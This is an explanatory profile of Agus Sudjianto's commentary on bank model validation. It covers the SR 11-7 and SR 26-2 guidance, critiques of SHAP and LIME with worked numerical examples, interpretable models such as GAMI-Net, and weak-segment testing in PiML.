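# Agus Sudjianto's LinkedIn and conference commentary on explainable machine learning, model validation and AI hype

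## Sudjianto's career, his public writing and the banking rules he argues from

Agus Sudjianto is an engineer who ran model risk management at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States. Since leaving in 2024, he has taught, advised software companies and commented in public on how organisations, especially banks, should test machine-learning models before relying on them. A model here is a procedure that turns data about a person, a loan or a market into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Machine learning builds these procedures by fitting them to past cases, often with so many interacting terms that nobody can tell from the formula why the model produced a given estimate.

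In the abstract of *Performance Is Not All You Need*, a 2024 keynote for Loyola University Chicago, Sudjianto argues that good scores on performance metrics are not enough to judge a model by. He says that prominent failures have followed the rush to adopt complex models, and that other industries could borrow the methods banks have spent over a decade learning to manage this kind of risk. He applies the same thinking to SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a trained model, and to the language-model systems that vendors now sell to banks.

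Sudjianto bases much of his argument on banking rules, and US regulators replaced the main one in April 2026. He also relies heavily on his own long experience, which he now earns money from in several ways.

### From Ford to Wells Fargo

Sudjianto started out at Ford, managing work in product development, computer-aided engineering and quality improvement, according to UNC Charlotte's *SDS Welcomes Agus Sudjianto as the new Executive in Residence* (2024). He has a doctorate in engineering from Wayne State University and a master's degree in system design and management from MIT. He also co-wrote *Design and Modeling for Computer Experiments*, which addresses a problem familiar to engineers at companies like Ford, how to learn the most from a few simulations when each one is expensive. He has since carried this approach over to language models, and a workshop he led in 2025 included a session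 on using designed experiments to generate test questions for them.

He moved into banking as head of quantitative risk at Bank of America, then went to Lloyds Banking Group in Britain. UNC Charlotte's *Agus Sudjianto* lists his posts there as modelling and analytics director and chief model risk officer. At Wells Fargo he was executive vice president and head of model risk, and sat on the bank's management committee. According to Process Excellence Network's *Agus Sudjianto*, he also chaired the bank's model risk committee and left in spring 2024 after more than 11 years. He therefore joined by early 2013, so he spent most of the life of the 2011 US guidance on model risk applying it at one very large bank.

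Sudjianto has run the process that decides whether a bank may use a machine-learning model, which few of the many academics who criticise such models have done. He did this in a setting with large staffs and on-site examiners, and advice that worked there may not suit a hospital or a small lender.

UNC Charlotte appointed him executive in residence at its School of Data Science on 1 July 2024. He co-teaches a course on model risk management there and advises the university's Center for TAIMing AI.

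### Where he speaks

Sudjianto's LinkedIn posts are the hardest part of his output to check, because web searches turn up none of their text. His followers there can presumably read them, but a view attributed to "a Sudjianto post" is hard for anyone else to confirm, so his signed papers, talks and interviews are safer sources.

Sudjianto was already speaking publicly about model risk while at Wells Fargo. Marian Miner Cook Athenaeum's *Responsible AI in Finance* (2023) announced his dinner talk at Claremont McKenna College that February on the financial and non-financial risks of models in banks. He spoke more often after he left. Talking Tuesdays with Fancy Quant's *Agus Sudjianto on Machine Learning, AI, and Validation*, recorded soon after his retirement, is one of his several conversations with that podcast. Evalueserve's *Navigating AI in Risk* is a video interview on how predictive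 and generative AI differ. The Global Association of Risk Professionals' (GARP) *Chapter Meeting Recording* (2025) comes from a webinar it held with Deloitte Malaysia, where he gave a fireside chat and joined the panel. The trade publication WatersTechnology profiled him in *The bank quant who wants to stop genAI hallucinating*, which focuses on his belief that he has found a way to validate large language models.

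Sudjianto's papers give more detail than his talks. The most useful one on ordinary predictive models is *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), which he wrote with Aijun Zhang of Wells Fargo. It draws on their years of working under the 2011 guidance.

### His commercial interests

Three companies have a stake in people taking his advice.

The first is H2O.ai, a machine-learning software firm. In June 2024 it announced, in *H2O.ai Taps Agus Sudjianto to Make GenAI Trustworthy*, that it had appointed him senior vice president for risk and technology to develop products that test generative AI for safety, reliability and compliance. The firm lists two of his former employers, Wells Fargo and Bank of America, among its users. In December 2024 it published Sudjianto and Zhang's validation paper as a booklet under its own name. The June announcement strongly emphasizes PiML (Python Interpretable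 Machine Learning), a toolkit that Sudjianto championed at Wells Fargo and then released as open-source software. H2O.ai calls PiML the industry standard but doesn't say how many firms use it.

Solytics Partners, which sells model risk software, was a sponsor of a New York conference on 4 and 5 March 2025. Its *Events & Webinars* lists Sudjianto as senior advisor and says he was to present there alongside the company's chief executive, while its booth was to show a product called MoDeVa. Solytics Partners' *MoDeVa* describes the product as his successor to PiML. MoDeVa covers much of what he recommends in his talks, from building interpretable models to testing how they hold up when inputs are noisy or conditions change. UNC Charlotte's *Mastering Modern AI* advertised a two-day workshop in July 2025 with Sudjianto as lead instructor, taught using MoDeVa, at $1,500 per person for non-member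 organisations.

Sudjianto's most recent tie is to KnowlytiX, a company that sells checks on the output of AI agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out a task in steps and can use tools. The biography accompanying *Beyond "Prompt and Pray"*, last updated on 27 July 2026, lists him as chief scientist but doesn't say when he started. His co-author on the book, Wing Yan Lau, is the company's chief technology officer. The tie matters because KnowlytiX distributes FinStructBench, a benchmark Sudjianto co-wrote that scores language models on retrieving facts from financial documents, and Leanpub's *KnowlytiX* lists the benchmark as the company's own research.

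Sudjianto's commercial interest in his advice is less worrying than it might be if he had formed his opinions after taking the job. He was already promoting interpretable models when he worked for a bank, and he gave the software away. But his advice now closely matches his company's product. He warns against letting one language model grade another, and he is chief scientist of a firm that markets a verifier that is not a language model. He may well be right, but the case should rest on results that people outside the company can reproduce.

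### What can go wrong with a credit score

Model risk is the chance of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. A credit-scoring model, for example, can cause harm in either way.

Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to each of 10,000 applicants and loses 60% of the balance whenever a borrower defaults. Its model puts the average chance of default at 2%. The expected loss is then

10,000 × $10,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 = $1.2 million.

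If the bank earns $1.5 million on these loans before losses, it expects to make $0.3 million after them. But if the true default rate is 4%, the loss doubles to $2.4 million and the bank ends up $0.9 million down. In that case, the software ran without crashing, and the model's estimate for each applicant looked plausible but was too low.

This can happen in ordinary ways. The developers can learn only from people the bank has lent to, so the training data includes few applicants of the sort the bank used to turn away. They may also have trained the model on years of low unemployment. Even a sound model can do damage if a manager takes a score built to accept or reject credit-card customers and uses it to set mortgage rates.

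Model validation means trying to find such problems, and the people who do it should be independent of the people who built the model. One reason is that developers want to see their work in use, and their bonuses may depend on it. Another, which may be harder to fix, is that developers test for the problems they have thought of. If it never occurred to them that rejected applicants are missing from the data, they will test the model on the same data and find nothing wrong.

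A validator would first check this score's conceptual soundness, meaning whether the data, inputs, structure and assumptions suit the purpose. This includes checking whether the past borrowers resemble next year's applicants, whether the predicted risk rises with debt, as it should, and whether a simpler model would do as well. In outcome analysis, the validator would then compare predictions with what borrowers did and look for the groups or conditions where the model does worst. Someone has to keep monitoring the model after launch because the applicants and the economy both change. Sudjianto and Zhang organise validation around the same aims of a sound concept, valid outcomes and consistent monitoring.

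Independence puts validators at a disadvantage. They know the model less well than its builders do, and they often see it late, when the business is impatient to start using it. If the bank bought the score from a vendor, they may never see the code. Their work matters only if they can get a model changed or stopped, which is part of what regulators mean by effective challenge.

### The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7

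For fifteen years, the main US text on model risk management was guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 as SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text as Bulletin 2011-12, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in June 2017 with technical changes. When Sudjianto speaks of the lessons banks have learned, he mostly means lessons from working under this guidance.

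Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, says banks invested heavily in periodic validation, documentation and organisational structures in response to the guidance. It adds that, according to the industry and the OCC, the guidance was in practice more of a rulebook than its drafters had intended, especially for community banks. In 2025, the OCC had already clarified that it did not require those banks to validate every model annually.

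Some of this weariness shows in Sudjianto's own events. Vectice's webinar on model documentation, *Shaping the Future of Model Risk with Agus Sudjianto*, started from the complaint that banks spend too much time and money on documents that have little business value and that developers have no enthusiasm for writing. Vectice has its own reasons to stress the problem, but the complaint is consistent with what Orrick reports. It also makes it harder to treat banking as the model for everyone else. Fifteen years of SR 11-7 produced real expertise in finding bad models, but it also produced a lot of paperwork, and it is much less clear how much that paperwork helps to find them.

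### The 2026 replacement, SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve issued it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it through *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also used the bulletin to rescind its handbook on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

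The agencies have kept much of their old thinking. Validation still consists of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, and the agencies still want critical review by people with expertise, independence and influence. They also accept that an accurate, well-built model can carry high risk if misused. In a passage that directly helps Sudjianto's case, they suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical evidence of soundness when a model has no theory that a validator could usefully check.

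The force of the document has changed more than its concepts. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, lists that disclaimer among the key changes. Examiners can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. But a validator who wants to block a profitable credit score can no longer win the argument just by citing the guidance, and will need to show what the model could cost.

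Banks are now supposed to match their effort to a model's materiality, which combines how much depends on the model (its exposure) with what the bank uses it for (its purpose). A score that decides a large share of a bank's lending deserves thorough and repeated testing. If the bank uses a similar score only to choose who receives a leaflet, it may only need to record the model and watch for changes in its use. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, treats this as the central shift from the old approach.

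The separation of developers from validators has also loosened a little. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organizes its risk department. Reviewers still need enough independence to stay objective, and banks should still manage conflicts of interest between the two groups. A bank could read this as permission to cut bureaucracy that added nothing, or to seat validators next to developers without safeguards for their independence.

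### Whether the new guidance covers generative AI

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve states that generative AI and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The OCC repeats the exclusion in its own bulletin, but secondary accounts of SR 26-2 contradict each other about which AI models it covers.

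A machine-learning credit score is therefore covered if it meets the agencies' definition of a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. A chatbot that answers customers' questions about their loans is outside the guidance, but under the same footnote banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for whatever the guidance omits. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this, with some justice, for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest cases alone. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July CRA was still describing that request as planned.

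The boundary will be hard to maintain in practice. If a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes an income figure to a conventional credit score, only the score is in scope. But the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its inherent risk, so anyone validating the score has to test how often the language model gets income wrong, even though that model is excluded.

The regulatory backing for Sudjianto's advice therefore now depends on the type of model. On predictive models, he is interpreting principles that US regulators still endorse, though less insistently than before. On generative AI, he is proposing that banks extend those principles to systems the regulators have deliberately left out, which requires evidence that the methods work there.

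## Deciding whether to trust an explanation of a model

Developers who submit a machine-learning credit score for validation often attach a report showing how many points each input added to or subtracted from an applicant's score. A complex model doesn't supply that breakdown, so a separate program computes it after training, which makes it a post-hoc explanation. Sudjianto advises against relying on such reports for high-stakes decisions and wants banks to use models whose own terms show what each input does. In the workshop paper *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) warn that a black box with an explanation attached can be harder to defend to regulators.

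### How SHAP and LIME work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, switching off some of its inputs at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a short linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The paper warns that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear formula.

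SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's prediction and a baseline prediction. Imagine starting from the baseline and putting in the applicant's real values one at a time, noting how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. In symbols, the share of input i is

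φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore the change when i joins S, and the first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

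Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only division with three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so general-purpose SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

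### Two models with the same explanation

This example isn't Sudjianto's. Let a be 1 if an applicant has recently missed a payment, and b be 1 if the applicant's credit card is near its limit. One model assigns risk points by the formula f = 2a + 3b + 4ab, so having both problems adds 4 more points than the sum of their separate effects. Another model uses g = 4a + 5b.

| Missed payment (a) | Card near limit (b) | f | g |
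|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

For an applicant with both problems, compared with a baseline with neither, the missed payment adds 2 points under f if it goes in first and 6 if it goes in second (9 − 3), so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The card adds 3 or 7, averaging 5. Under g the values are also 4 and 5, because g has no interaction and the order makes no difference.

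The two SHAP reports are identical, but f gives 2 points to an applicant whose only problem is a missed payment, while g gives 4. If the applicant with both problems pays down the card, f drops by 7 points and g by 5. Although the arithmetic in the report is correct, one number per input can't show a joint effect separately, so Shapley's rule splits the 4 interaction points equally between the two inputs.

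Fitted to these four rows with equal weights, LIME's linear formula also has coefficients of 4 and 5 for both models, though for f it predicts 8 points for the applicant instead of 9. LIME has a second problem, which is that its coefficients depend on a setting for how quickly a row's weight falls with distance. If each switched-off input halves the weight, the coefficients for f become about 4.7 and 5.7, even though the model hasn't changed.

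### Testing the explainers against a known answer

An explanation of a black box is usually hard to check because nobody knows the true reasons for the model's output. Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang avoided this problem in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models* by running LIME and Kernel SHAP on models that can be read directly. They used ten public datasets, five for predicting quantities and five for classification, with between 546 and 48,842 examples each. One was German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants.

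The study trained four kinds of model on each dataset. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) and GAMI-Net also allow effects for pairs of inputs. The fourth was a small neural network that software can rewrite exactly as a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the data. For 50 random test cases per model, the study ranked the inputs by importance according to the model itself and according to each of the two explainers on default settings. It then compared the rankings using a weighted Kendall's tau, which counts disagreements near the top more heavily. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

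Averaging the published scores over the datasets gives the following.

| Model | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| EBM | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely. On aquatic toxicity data, LIME scored 0.998 for the neural network and −0.041 for the GAM. SHAP scored 0.762 for GAMI-Net on census data but 0.338 on German Credit. Neither tool was consistently better, so a validator couldn't have known in advance which one to trust.

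In a separate test on German Credit, the researchers made the neural network increasingly complex. With 634 linear regions, LIME placed an average of only 12.8% of the top five inputs in the right position, and SHAP 18.8%. Agreement between the two tools on both position and sign fell from 0.820 at 11 regions to 0.244. But the gap between training and test accuracy had already started to widen at around 150 regions, a sign of overfitting, so a validator should have rejected the 634-region network regardless of its explanation.

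The low scores on GAMs are odd. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the usual form of SHAP is perfectly faithful to a GAM without interactions, even when the inputs depend on each other, so this should have been SHAP's easiest case, but it was its worst. Sampling error may be part of the reason, and the rankings may also have compared different things. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that a LIME coefficient is a slope, while a Shapley value is a contribution. For example, income may have a steep slope and still contribute nothing to the prediction for an applicant with an average income. The study is good evidence that default LIME and SHAP reports shouldn't be accepted without checking, but much weaker evidence that Shapley values themselves misdescribe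 a model.

### Building the explanation into the model

Sudjianto proposes restricting the model instead, so that nobody has to estimate an explanation. The prediction is a constant, plus a curve for each input (its main effect), plus a surface for each of a few pairs of inputs (their interaction). A validator can plot every term and add them up to get exactly the model's output. In the example above, the validator would read 2a, 3b and 4ab directly from the model.

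This form alone doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the result, so Sudjianto and his colleagues add constraints. *GAMI-Net* (2020), which he wrote with Zebin Yang and Zhang, presents a neural network of the same name with three constraints. Sparsity keeps only the most important effects. Heredity allows a pair only if at least one of its inputs also matters alone. Marginal clarity keeps a pair's effect from duplicating the effects of its individual inputs. Later software for GAMI-Net added monotonicity, which pushes a curve to go only up or only down where experts expect it to. In lending, for example, a worse credit history should never lower the predicted chance of default. Validators can check such expectations on the plots, which is a large part of assessing conceptual soundness.

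Banks often prefer boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to rewrite such a model in the same form without approximation. If each tree makes at most two splits in a row, each of its end points depends on at most two inputs. The first step, aggregation, groups the end points by the inputs they use, such as only debt, only income, or both, and adds up each group separately.

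The next step, purification, is needed because an effect can be split between a pair and its members in many ways. It repeatedly subtracts the average of each row and column of the pair's table and moves those averages into the main effects. If the four combinations of a and b in the example are equally common, the term 4ab becomes an interaction of +1 when a and b match and −1 when they differ, and the rest moves into the main effects and the constant. For the applicant with both problems, the prediction is 3.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 1 = 9. The total is exact, but the split depends on which applicants the averages cover, so even an inherently interpretable model involves a choice of reference.

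The last step, attribution, gives each input its main effect plus half of every pairwise interaction it belongs to. Yang and colleagues note that this sum is exactly the input's Shapley value. Sudjianto's method therefore produces Shapley values, but it calculates them from known terms and shows the interactions alongside. He is best read as objecting that SHAP estimates these values and leaves out the interactions, both of which a validator can test for.

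### What the restriction costs in accuracy

Yang and colleagues trained boosted trees of different depths and averaged the results over ten runs. Depth 1 allows no interactions between variables, depth 2 allows interactions between pairs, and depth 5 is close to an ordinary black box. The bike-rental figures are prediction errors, so lower is better. The credit figures are AUCs, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (such as a defaulter) above a random negative one, so higher is better.

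| Dataset | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 0.662 | 0.413 | 0.401 | 0.395 |
| Taiwan credit cards (AUC) | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| Simulated credit (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.753 |

Limiting the trees to pairs raised the error on bike rentals by nearly 5%. On the two credit datasets, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023), another paper Sudjianto co-wrote, similarly concedes that interpretable models in general give up small gains in predictive performance.

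This is encouraging for lenders, but it comes from a few tabular datasets chosen by people who favour the method, and none of these papers calculates what a small loss of AUC would cost on a large loan book. The word "interpretable" can also overstate how easy these models are to understand. The depth-2 model for Taiwan had on average 18 main effects and 93 pairs, which is more plots than most validators will study carefully. The researchers added monotonicity constraints to one such model and pruned it to 15 main effects and 24 pairs, with an AUC of 0.772. I consider the pruned version the real test of the idea, and it did well.

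### The case for post-hoc explanation

Defenders of SHAP can answer the two-model example with the extended Shapley values that Bordt and von Luxburg describe, which report interactions separately. These values recover any additive model whose interactions involve no more inputs than the report allows for. With pairs included, the report on f gives 2, 3 and a joint effect of 4, while the report on g still gives 4 and 5, with a joint effect of 0. The interaction was missing from the original report because the developer asked for one number per input. But interactions among more inputs need longer reports, which soon become as hard to read as the model.

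An explanation can also be useful without being exact. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. LIME's approximate explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheism examples. The accuracy score had not revealed this. A scoring model bought from a vendor could have a similar flaw. If the vendor won't share the code, the validator can't rebuild the model as a GAMI-Net but can still use LIME and Kernel SHAP, which only require submitting cases and seeing the outputs.

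Selbæk and Hammer offer more systematic support. They reason that a good explanation should let someone rebuild the model's predictions. They therefore turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up its feature effects, and scored it on unseen data. Across 13 real datasets, where inputs were often related, SHAP did best of the four methods tested, which included LIME. They also found that some popular quality measures rate a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one, which is a reason to be careful with any single fidelity score.

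Oh (2024) defends post-hoc explanations on philosophical grounds in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. He argues that an explanation simplifies a model much as an interpretable model simplifies the world, and that scientists have always learned from simplifications whose limits they know. In his main example, researchers explained a model trained on pancreas tissue and noticed that hormone-producing cell clusters lay closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes. They then tested the pattern statistically, controlling for age, sex and body mass. Oh admits that he relies on a single case study and gives no measure of how much inaccuracy is acceptable. His argument supports using SHAP to find things worth testing, but a bank may want to use it as the final reason for approving a model.

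### Explaining the model or explaining the borrowers

*Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, makes that second use harder to defend. It describes an experiment on simulated data with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The outcome came from a linear formula, so Cickovic and Serafino knew how much each input truly mattered. They fitted four kinds of model and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, repeating this 500 times. The rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true one when the inputs were independent, but typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when the inputs were correlated, even though the median correlation between pairs was only about 0.20. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

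Selbæk and Hammer found that SHAP performed best on related inputs, which seems to contradict this result, but they scored explanations against the model, while Cickovic and Serafino scored them against the process that generated the data. If two inputs move together, a model can rely on the wrong one and still predict well, and a faithful explanation will then show the wrong one as important. The Bank Underground experiment can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a model that learned a different rule. Either is a problem for a validator who wants to know what drives default.

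Retraining a model can show that an explanation of it is unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when inputs are correlated, no feature ranking can at once reflect the model, stay stable when developers retrain it, and put every input in order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. The proof covers any feature ranking, including one read directly from an interpretable model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own models, where strong correlation can make an interaction look like a curved effect of a single input.

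Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better tools won't close this gap. Accuracy tests compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and fidelity tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model's process for reaching an answer matches the process that produces the outcome in the world. They discuss networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays partly by using the left and right markers on the images. The explanations correctly showed this, but recognizing that the markers were irrelevant required outside knowledge. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

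Oh had defended the practice, but here he and Jin set a limit on it that also applies to Sudjianto's alternative. They point out that a constraint built into a model is an assumption someone made. A bank that forces predicted risk to rise with debt can't then cite the rising curve as evidence that debt causes default. Inherently interpretable models have the real advantage of removing doubt about what the model does, but they don't reduce doubt about why borrowers default.

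### What to ask before accepting a SHAP report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every local additive explanation depends on assumptions its user should state, and it provides a reporting checklist. The checklist and the evidence above suggest these questions for the developer.

- What claim is the report supposed to support? It can help show that a score relies on a suspicious input. It can't show that an input causes default, or how far a customer's score would improve if one input changed.
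- Compared with whom? In the example, if the baseline applicant already has a card near its limit, the card's Shapley value falls from 5 to 0 and the missed payment's rises from 4 to 6. The developer should justify the baseline and show the results for another reasonable one.
- How did the software fill in missing inputs? Suppose a score uses monthly repayment and ignores loan amount, but the two always move together. SHAP's interventional version gives loan amount no credit, though it may test the model on impossible loans. The conditional version avoids those loans but gives loan amount half the credit.
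- Where are the interactions? The developer should report the largest pairs, and the validator can check them by changing two inputs separately and then together.
- Does the ranking survive retraining with new random seeds? If related inputs keep swapping places, it's safer to report them as a group, as Cickovic and Serafino suggest.
- How well does the explanation predict the model's output on new cases? If it does badly, the validator shouldn't use it to describe the model.

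Before doing all this, I would ask for a depth-2 model trained on the same data, with sensible constraints and its minor effects pruned. If it predicts about as well as the black box, as it did on the credit data above, the bank can use it and doesn't need the SHAP report. If it predicts clearly worse, the bank knows how much accuracy the black box adds, and the validator can use the SHAP report to decide what to test next.

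## Challenging a predictive model before a bank uses it

A validator can find a serious flaw in a credit score and still fail to stop the bank from using it. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) therefore makes effective challenge depend on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance of the same title keeps much of this list but replaces incentives with independence.

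Reviewers need competence to design tests that the developers didn't think of. Without it, they will probably rerun the developers' code, get the same accuracy figure and check that the documentation has all its sections. They also need independence, because reviewers whose bonuses depend on the launch may describe a serious weakness as a minor limitation. If they lack standing, the head of lending may ignore an excellent report and launch the model anyway. The bank gets a signed report in all these cases, so an outsider may struggle to tell a real review from a formality.

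The managers who use a model can't replace validators because, according to the 2011 text, they rarely challenge results that benefit them. A lending manager, for example, may be slower to complain about a score that approves too many applicants than about one that rejects too many.

While still at Wells Fargo, Sudjianto told H2O.ai's founder, Sri Ambati, in *Fireside Chat* that the bank had one independent validator for every three model developers. Validators reported through a separate line to the chief risk officer and decided whether a model could go into production.

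That ratio is expensive, and Sudjianto gives no evidence that it is the right one. Staffing may also be getting tighter. The trade publication Risk.net, on its topic page *Large language models (LLMs)*, summarises benchmarking data on resource cuts in model risk teams and reports that model managers expect the business side to take charge of testing AI models. Sudjianto and Zhang accept that developers can do some validation work if independent people review it critically. A small team could let developers run the standard tests, repeat a few itself, and spend the rest of its time on questions the developers didn't ask, but it would still need the power to refuse a model.

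### Why good performance isn't enough

In the abstract of "Performance Is Not All You Need", published by Loyola University Chicago, Sudjianto writes that ordinary software is deterministic, whereas a machine-learning model will make some mistakes even if its code has no bugs. Testers therefore need to look for those mistakes and reduce the risk from them before launch. He gave the same talk at UNC Charlotte on 30 April 2024, and the Center for TAIMing AI's *Developing Trustworthy AI* reports that he wanted measures of risk and interpretability alongside accuracy.

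On the lending-software company GDS Link's podcast, in *Agus Sudjianto Discusses Democratizing AI, Interpretable Machine Learning, and Lessons from Crises*, he traced this attitude to his earlier work designing engines at Ford. An engine has to survive both a Minnesota winter and the heat of Death Valley. He wants validators to test a model to failure in the same way, to learn how it fails, how badly and why, so that the bank can fix the cause or manage the risk.

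Machine-learning researchers often define validation more narrowly than Sudjianto does. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) calls a model valid if it keeps performing well on new, independent data from the population of interest. A credit-scoring model could meet that definition and still fail Sudjianto's tests, because next year's applicants may come from a different population or the model's errors may mostly affect one group.

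The narrower definition lets a bank compare one number with a limit, while a search for possible failures has no obvious end. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest starting with what could go wrong for the business, then deciding how to measure it and what level is acceptable. They also scale the depth of testing to the risk, as the 2026 guidance does. This approach is a reasonable answer to the complaint about cost, but it leaves the bank to choose the limits, which is the hard part.

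### Data, inputs and structure

The first half of their procedure covers conceptual soundness. A validator can do most of it before checking how the model performs on particular groups.

| Step | What the validator asks | Measure | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Are the records complete, accurate, consistent and relevant? | Missing values, impossible values and outliers | Many applicants have no recorded income |
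| Choice of inputs | Does each input have a sensible link to the outcome? | Each input's predictive value, and the effect of small changes in it | A slightly lower income transforms the score |
| Model structure | Do the method and its assumptions suit the data and purpose? | Each stated assumption against the data | The model assumes a straight-line effect, but the real one is curved |
| Benchmarking | Does the added complexity improve anything? | Performance against simpler and more complex models | An interpretable model predicts just as well |
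| Replication | Did the result depend on luck in training? | Performance across resampled data and random seeds | Accuracy changes markedly with a new seed |

A dataset can pass the checks in the first row and still be misleading. Sudjianto told GDS Link that fintech lenders don't have the same obligation as banks to report loans to credit bureaus, so an applicant who has borrowed heavily from them can look normal. He recommends adding other data, such as transaction records.

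Sudjianto and Zhang's advice on choosing inputs is less convincing about causes. They recommend testing whether an input still helps to predict default once the other inputs are known. Location, for example, may no longer help once income and credit history are known. They treat an input that passes this test as more likely to be a cause, but it could also be correlated with something the bank never recorded, such as job security. The test is better suited to removing redundant inputs.

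### Searching for weak regions

Outcome analysis begins with a search for groups of cases where the model does badly. Sudjianto's team automated this search in PiML, a free toolkit. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit as supporting both model building and testing. Sudjianto told GDS Link that he and four others built it in about five months for a conference workshop. He also cited more than 300,000 downloads, though one user can download it many times.

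PiML's weak-region test divides the data into slices by one or two inputs and flags slices where performance falls below the average by more than a limit the validator sets. PiML's *WeakSpot* page uses a credit model with an average accuracy of about 0.82 and a threshold ratio of 1.1. A slice counts as weak if its accuracy is below 0.82 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.75, and it contains at least 100 cases. Another PiML test compares training and test performance within each slice. A large gap suggests that the model has overfitted there, while poor performance on both suggests that it is too simple.

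Suppose a model misjudges 500 of 10,000 loans, or 5%. One segment of 500 loans contains 150 of these errors, a rate of 30%. The other 9,500 loans contain 350, a rate of 3.7%. The weak segment therefore raises the overall error rate by only 1.3 percentage points, and a bank that limits the overall rate to 6% would still approve the model.

With the same ratio of 1.1, PiML would flag slices with accuracy below 0.95 ÷ 1.1, or 86.4%. Suppose this segment, whose accuracy is 70%, consists of the 500 self-employed borrowers with small deposits, out of 2,000 self-employed borrowers. If the other 1,500 have the usual 3.7% error rate, the whole group has about 205 errors and an accuracy of 89.7%, which passes. PiML would flag the segment only if the validator sliced by employment and deposit together. The validator also has to choose the ratio carefully, because at 1.1 a segment with a 13% error rate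 would pass, even though that is three and a half times the usual rate.

Searching more slices also produces more false alarms. If a model's true error rate is 5% everywhere, a slice of 100 loans has nearly a 3% chance of containing at least ten errors, twice the expected number, by chance. A validator who searches 200 such slices should expect five or six of them to look this bad. PiML's *Segmented* page lets users set a minimum sample size, which helps, but even a minimum of 100 cases may be too low.

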